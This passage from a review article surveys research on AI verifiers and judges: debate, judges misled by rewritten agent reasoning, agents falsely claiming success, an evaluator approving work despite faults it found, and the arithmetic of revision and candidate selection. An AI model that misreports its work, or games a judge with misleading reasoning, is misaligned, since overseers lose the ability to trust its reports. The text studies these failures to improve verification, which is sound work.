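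Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. Debate reduced how often the three successful judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points, with little change in how often they rejected correct ones. The critic's first message was enough, since removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in these pairings. On code, adding a second consultant did not close the gap, so the gain didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

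Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In each pairing, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show whether debate needs both. The size of the gain also depended on the prompt, since a simpler prompt for the first pairing raised the consultancy score and cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

### Judges who start with a wrong belief

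*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

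Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more wrong answers to correct.

For model judges, the researchers wrote the true or false belief into the instructions. They also tested the same models without an induced belief.

| Judge's accuracy before and after debate | No induced belief | Induced belief, half true and half false |
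|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |

Only three of these ten changes were statistically significant, and all three were improvements: GPT-5.2 with no induced belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. The title's claim about weaker AI models is therefore too broad. Among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if they met strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first part of these instructions rather than failing to understand the debate.

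The researchers also had groups of judges discuss a debate before deciding. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed when the groups mixed different models and personas. When only one judge knows something, discussion can spread that knowledge or lead the judge to abandon it.

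### Does debate work by supplying missing information?

The paper on the belief experiments suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The human judges knew little about the topics, while the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data. This would also explain why debate helped so much when only the debaters could read the story. But the belief experiments did not vary how much information the judges had, and people differ from language models in many other ways. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, probably knew fewer of the facts than the larger judges, yet it fell from 72% to 48% after debate, perhaps because it was too weak to evaluate the arguments.

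Elasky and colleagues found that a critic can help even when no information is hidden from the judge. Their judges had the full problem and solution, yet three of the five gained substantially from a critic. The critic contributed computation, for example by finding an input on which a program fails. The judge could confirm the failure more easily than it could have found the input. Together, the studies support the broader claim that debate helps when a debater supplies a fact or a piece of reasoning that the judge lacks but can check.

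In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) give each debater's message a likelihood ratio, like a verdict in the earlier odds formula. They prove that competition alone doesn't guarantee a ratio other than 1, so the messages may add no evidence. If the judge ignores both debaters, neither can gain by being informative, and the judge is right to ignore uninformative messages. This is a worst case, so it is consistent with experiments in which debate helped.

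Real judges can do worse than this, because they may believe uninformative messages. When Chen and colleagues used competitive debate to find errors in GPT-4's answers, the debate performed far worse than the better of the two models working alone. The debaters misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. Of the three protocols tested, only a version with instructions to add missing evidence and concede correct points had a higher average than the better single model.

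### When should a verifier see less?

In theory, extra information never hurts on average, because an ideal verifier can ignore whatever is useless. Withholding information can help only if the verifier would misuse it, for example by anchoring on the generator's conclusion.

Song's comparison of review conditions gives weak evidence on withholding requirements. Reviewer models from other companies examined the work with or without the original request. Leaving out the request changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song did not test whether chance could explain these differences, and they depend on how the analysis treats failed calls. Eight of the 90 Flash reviews without the request failed, and Song left them out. Scoring them as empty reviews would lower that condition's F1 from 27.0% to roughly 24.6%, removing most of the three-point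 gain.

The effect of withholding the request should also depend on the error. A reviewer that hasn't seen the request can still notice that a tutorial contradicts itself. But it can't tell whether a payroll function should count the last day of a pay period, because that depends on what the user asked for.

There is a stronger case for withholding the generator's reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) examined judges that read recordings of web agents, including the agents' actions, stated reasoning and screenshots. The researchers changed only the reasoning in 800 recordings. In one case, a user wanted a hotel from 30 March and the agent clicked on 31 March. The judge noticed the mistake when it read the original reasoning. When the reasoning was rewritten to say that the agent had selected the right date, the judge accepted the work, even though the wrong click was still in the recording.

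All nine judge models were vulnerable to some degree. The most misleading rewrites led GPT-4o to accept 27 percentage points more of the failed runs. Warning it not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase to 18 points. Longer deliberation and voting over repeated judgments also helped, but neither solved the problem.

Removing the reasoning altogether made several judges recognize fewer of the successful runs, with a drop of up to 13 points, probably because the agent's actions were harder to interpret without an explanation. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such measures mostly make a judge stricter, without making it better at telling success from failure.

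Whether to remove the reasoning before judging depends on how often it misleads. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones when the reasoning is honest, a likelihood ratio of 4. If misleading reasoning raises the acceptance rate for failed runs to 45%, the ratio falls to 1.8. If removing the reasoning lowers the acceptance rate for successful runs to 67% and leaves the rate for failed runs at 20%, the ratio is about 3.4. Under these assumptions, removing honest reasoning weakens the judge's evidence much less than misleading reasoning can.

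A verifier can also read the reasoning without accepting it as evidence. The successful judges in the debate experiments did this with the critic's message, and the verifier built by Sun and colleagues does something similar with the agent's record. A verifier can also reach a first verdict before it sees the reasoning. For the payroll function, a reviewer could count the days before reading the agent's remarks. But the reviewer needs to know from the start about any requirements the user added during the conversation.

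## Why can a verifier with good access still fail?

A verifier that can run the payroll function on the company's server has all the access it needs to discover the crash. But the company benefits only if the verifier runs the function, recognizes the crash as a fault and reports it, and the agent then repairs the function without breaking something else.

### Looking in the wrong place

*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) studied simulation programs that language models write from a company's records. Staff use these programs to ask what would have happened if something had gone differently. The usual check tests whether a program reproduces the recorded outcomes, and one program for a loan office passed it perfectly. That program read how long each applicant took to fill in a form, but ignored the durations and assumed one day for everyone.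 It passed because every applicant in the records had taken one day. For an applicant who finished in one second, its answer was a day late. The check could have run the program on any input, but it used only inputs on which the defect made no difference.

The researchers' method, Vouch, alters the same kind of input for another applicant and checks that the output changes. Of the 277 wrong answers on programs by two Claude models, the usual check accepted 207 and Vouch accepted five. On the platform that accounted for most of this gain, Vouch also declined 123 of the 2,052 correct answers that the usual check had accepted.

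Some verifiers don't use the access they have. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also tested model judges that could run the programs. One built on Claude Haiku ran them in only 41.8% of cases, and one built on Claude Sonnet in 11 of 50. The judges decided the other cases by reading, much like the debate judges who summarized a critique instead of testing it.

Irrelevant material can also make a verifier less accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that burying the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors a judge found by two to five points. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the whole source. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. A news story has many acceptable summaries, so the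 judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

### Misreading the evidence

A verifier can also have the decisive evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Veritas* describes a customer-service task in which the verifier received both the conversation and the database, which recorded no identity check. One verifier written by a coding agent accepted the work anyway because a date of birth appeared in the conversation.

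On that set of tasks, four agent systems using the same underlying model each wrote a verifier for every task. All the verifiers judged from the same evidence, but their agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Veritas scored highest. It gives its agent a list of the available evidence, a library of domain rules and advice on writing fair checks. Without the advice, its score fell to 0.25 because the agent used the extra information to write more checks, which rejected correct work.

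*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could detect agents that claimed success without completing the task. In one test, GPT-4o read the agent's requests to other programs and scored 0.39, where 0.5 is chance. Its score rose to 0.54 with a checklist stating that read-only requests cannot complete a task that requires changing data. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better, but with the checklist it had both the evidence and a rule for interpreting it that a short program could have applied without error.

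### Finding a fault and approving the work anyway

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system that builds web applications. A planner expands a short request into a specification, and a generator writes the application. An evaluator then clicks through the pages in a browser, as a user would, and tests the server and the database. In the first version, the evaluator and the generator agreed on test criteria before each stage of the build, and one stage had 27. If the application fell below the threshold on any grading criterion, the generator received detailed feedback and tried again.

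The evaluator had browser access from the start, but in early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and revised its instructions. After several rounds its grading seemed reasonable to him, though it still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

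The evaluator became less useful as the generator improved. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught significant problems throughout a build. With Opus 4.6, the generator could handle many of the same tasks alone, so on those tasks the evaluator only added overhead. It still helped with harder parts, such as in a music-production application, where it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. It was less useful for judging the music because Claude cannot hear.

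A case report like this can establish that a failure happens, and anyone can check a particular finding, such as the dead record button, by opening the application. But the report can't show how often the evaluator wrongly approves work, or how much the evaluator contributed to the final quality. The engineer compared the full system with a single agent on a request for a game maker. Only the full system's game responded to input, but that system also had a planner and cost more than 20 times as much. In a related experiment on page design, the first drafts were better than usual even before the evaluator had commented, probably because the generator had read the grading criteria. The engineer used his own judgment as the standard throughout and gives no error rates.

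### Acting on a report

A model may still fail to fix an error that a verifier has correctly reported. In an experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models answered four-option questions and were then told truthfully whether each answer was right. This feedback raised accuracy by only 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided review, depending on the model. Guessing at random among the other three options would fix a third of the errors on average.

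A verifier's false reports can do more harm than no report at all. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to requests with several constraints, such as a required length or format, and used a program to count how many constraints each revision satisfied.

| Feedback before revision | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| None, first answer | 84% |
| Reports from a judge that could not see the task | 70% |
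| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| A true list of the failed constraints | 90% |

The harm grew with each round. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much damage as one that couldn't see the task at all. These judges gave bad reports because they lacked access, but a judge with access can give the same kind of false report if it misreads the evidence.

### The break-even rule for revision

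Revision helps only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b

Accuracy improves when the first product is larger than the second, which means

f / b > a / (1 − a)

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and revision fixes 15% of the wrong answers and breaks 5% of the right ones. That fixes 30 answers and breaks 40, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. Accuracy falls even though the fix rate is three times the break rate, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

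| Accuracy before revision | f / b must exceed | Net change per 1,000 answers if f = 15% and b = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +50 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | −10 |
| 90% | 9 | −30 |
| 95% | 19 | −40 |

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that revision is especially risky for reasoning models because they already answer most questions correctly. At 95% accuracy, even a system that fixed every wrong answer would lower overall accuracy if it also changed more than one in 19 right answers to wrong ones.

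Repeated revision follows the same rule. According to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), if both rates stay constant, accuracy approaches f / (f + b) from any starting point. In the example, this limit is 75%. A system that starts at 80% falls to 79%, then 78.2%, and continues towards 75%, while one that starts at 60% rises towards it. In practice, the rates can change between rounds. Samanta and colleagues found that models became worse at recognizing the correct answers that remained in the revision loop.

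In a system that revises only rejected work, the verifier partly determines both f, the share of wrong answers that get fixed, and b, the share of correct answers that get broken, as in Dastidar's formula for the recalculation loop. New access can raise f by exposing more errors. But when 80% of the initial answers are correct, each percentage point that false alarms add to b cancels four points of f.

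### Experiments on fixing and breaking

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, measured both rates for seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of multi-step reasoning questions. Repeated self-correction lowered the accuracy of four models, including GPT-5. Of the other three, o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. These three broke fewer than 0.5% of their right answers, but that figure describes these models and questions and is not a general limit. By the break-even rule, a system with 80% accuracy that fixes 15% of its errors can break up to 3.75% of its right answers without losing accuracy.

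When GPT-4o-mini was then told to verify its answer first, its break rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A single round at a 2% break rate can't lower the score by more than two points, so most of the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The instruction stopped the model from breaking correct answers, but it gave the model no new access, and the model still fixed almost no wrong answers.

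*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports a more favourable result: self-correction improved average accuracy on every benchmark tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, changed about 99% of its clues in Codenames, a word-association game, and did worse. A model that replaces nearly every answer improves only if its second attempts are better on average than its first.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) showed how much the rates depend on which model supplies information to which. Two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each attempted 500 arithmetic problems alone, then attempted them again after reading the other's worked solutions.

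| | Llama 3.2 reads Mistral's solutions | Mistral reads Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 419 | 173 |
| Fixed | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
| Broken | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |
| f / b | 1.5 | 13.9 |
| f / b needed to break even | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Right afterwards | 337 | 426 |

Llama 3.2 fixed about 40% of its errors, a respectable rate, and still lost 82 right answers overall.

Extra text can make a model more likely to break a program that already works. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and broke 28. When the request also included helper text from Mistral, it broke 100. The experiment included only working programs, so it can't show whether the same text would have helped repair broken ones.

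The overall change in accuracy doesn't show how often revision breaks right answers and how often it fixes wrong ones. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after self-correction. As Reitich notes, it may have broken eight answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all nine of its errors. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the answers to each question before and after revision.

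### How selection finds a verifier's mistakes

Unlike revision, generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score doesn't alter any right answers, but it can select a wrong answer that the verifier overrates. This becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a verifier scores correct programs at 80, and one candidate in 1,000 is a wrong program that it scores at 95. The chance of selecting such a program is about 1% with ten candidates and about 86% with 2,000.

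The simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) shows this effect. Each task had a hidden four-step program, with steps chosen from six operations such as "add 1" and "square". A candidate program's true score was the share of eight input–output examples that it matched. One verifier ran each candidate on the examples. The other, a statistical model trained on 1,000 scored programs, estimated the score from the candidate's operations and length without running it.

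A random candidate program had an average true score of 0.08. With 2,048 candidates, the verifier that ran the programs chose ones averaging 0.83. The learned verifier made its best choices with about 512 candidates. At 2,048, the average true score of its choices had fallen to 0.10, although the scores it gave them kept rising.

| Candidates | True score of the learned verifier's choice, relative to the choice made by running the programs |
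|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 16 | 64% |
| 128 | 40% |
| 512 | 31% |
| 2,048 | 13% |

Ordinary random error doesn't explain the fall. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that if the verifier's scores and the true scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then, in standardized units,

expected true score of the winner = ρ × expected highest verifier score

With ρ = 0.5, selection achieves half the gain of a perfect verifier, but extra candidates never make the result worse. They can do so only if the verifier makes systematic mistakes, such as always giving high scores to a particular kind of wrong program. This can happen even when the verifier meets the error-independence condition, because its mistakes can affect selection even if the generator doesn't share them.

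The decline didn't recur in a larger simulation with about ten billion possible programs. There the weak verifier's choices stopped improving after about 256 candidates, while a stronger learned verifier's choices kept improving up to 4,096. Even so, the stronger verifier reached only 59% of the score that running the programs would have achieved.

Tests with real models showed a similar pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least 32 solutions to each programming problem, and model judges scored them without running the code. When Haiku was also the judge, the solutions it chose achieved 84% of the best available test score with two candidates and 73% with 32. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the figure fell only from 86% to 82%, a change that could be chance. The researchers then found the solution in each set that Haiku overrated most. It overrated these by an average of 0.53 on a scale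 from 0 to 1, although nobody had told the generator to mislead the judge.

Running the programs worked perfectly in the simulation because the examples defined the true score. An ordinary test suite misses some errors, so selecting among enough candidates can find incorrect programs that pass every test.

### How to measure what access adds

To measure the value of access, an experimenter has to separate it from everything else that usually changes with it. Verifier gain, for example, measures the benefit of a whole verifier, including its reasoning ability. A suitable test could work as follows:

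1. Collect correct work, work with errors that careful reading can expose, and work with errors that only the added access can reveal.
2. Have one verifier model judge all of it with the access and again without it, keeping the instructions and the budget the same.
3. Spend the same budget on plain resampling, such as further readings by the verifier without access. If the aim is a better final product, also compare with fresh attempts by the generator.
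4. Record false acceptances and false rejections for each kind of work, and whether the verifier used its access.

For the payroll function, the access could be permission to run code on the server. Suppose the results were these:

| Verifier | Accepts the early-stopping loop | Accepts the crash | Rejects correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads once | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Reads repeatedly, same budget as running | 30% | 95% | 8% |
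| Can run the function | 30% | 5% | 5% |

Access would explain the improvement on the crash, since no amount of reading produced the same improvement. The improvement on the loop could come from extra computation, because repeated reading did just as well. If the verifier with access had still accepted most of the crashes, we could check its log to see whether it had failed to run the function or had run it and ignored the result.

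Any verifier can accept fewer wrong answers by accepting fewer answers overall, so false rejections matter too. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues therefore compare judges that accept the same share of answers. If the system also revises the work, the experimenter also needs the fix and break rates. Reitich keeps these separate from a verdict's error rates because a verdict doesn't change the answer.

Kumar and colleagues come closest to this design. They changed only what the judge could read, keeping the judge, the instructions and the scoring the same. On one collection of claims, each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty claims it flagged and the share of sound claims it did not flag. Three judges scored between 57% and 59% without the source and between 78% and 80% with it. The more expensive judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, so access made far more difference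 than price. In other tests, judges without the source still detected some errors, so not every error depended on access. For revision, they used an instruction to revise as the comparison, not a set of fresh attempts. Their measurements are more convincing than their theory, because only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance.

In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write programs that search source code for a type of bug. In one condition, the agents could still request builds and analyses but received a neutral receipt instead of the output. They succeeded much less often than agents that saw the output, even though both groups had the same agent software and 3,000-second limit. The difference measures how much the output helped the agents improve their own work, not how accurately a separate verifier would have judged it.

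Reddy M and Karmakar varied only the source of a verifier's labels. They trained a small coding model with rewards from a learned verifier, which they updated regularly using a tenth of the model's recent programs. The model's average final test score was 0.40 when the labels came from running those programs, 0.29 when they came from a model judge, and 0.06 when the verifier was not updated. The researchers report one training run for each condition, so the difference between the two kinds of label needs to be replicated.

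Some other comparisons change more than the verifier's access. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses the same model to judge answers with and without the record of an agent's tool calls, but with the record the model judges whether it supports every claim, and without the record it judges whether the answer is correct. OpenAI's reviewer gained repository access and code execution together. The VeriCUA comparison with and without file and database reads isolates access better, and it counted false acceptances. VeriHarness included a comparison with voting over ten attempts, but its verifier had the same access as the generator. None of these studies combines a controlled change in access with resampling on an equal budget and a separate count of the errors that only the added access could reveal.
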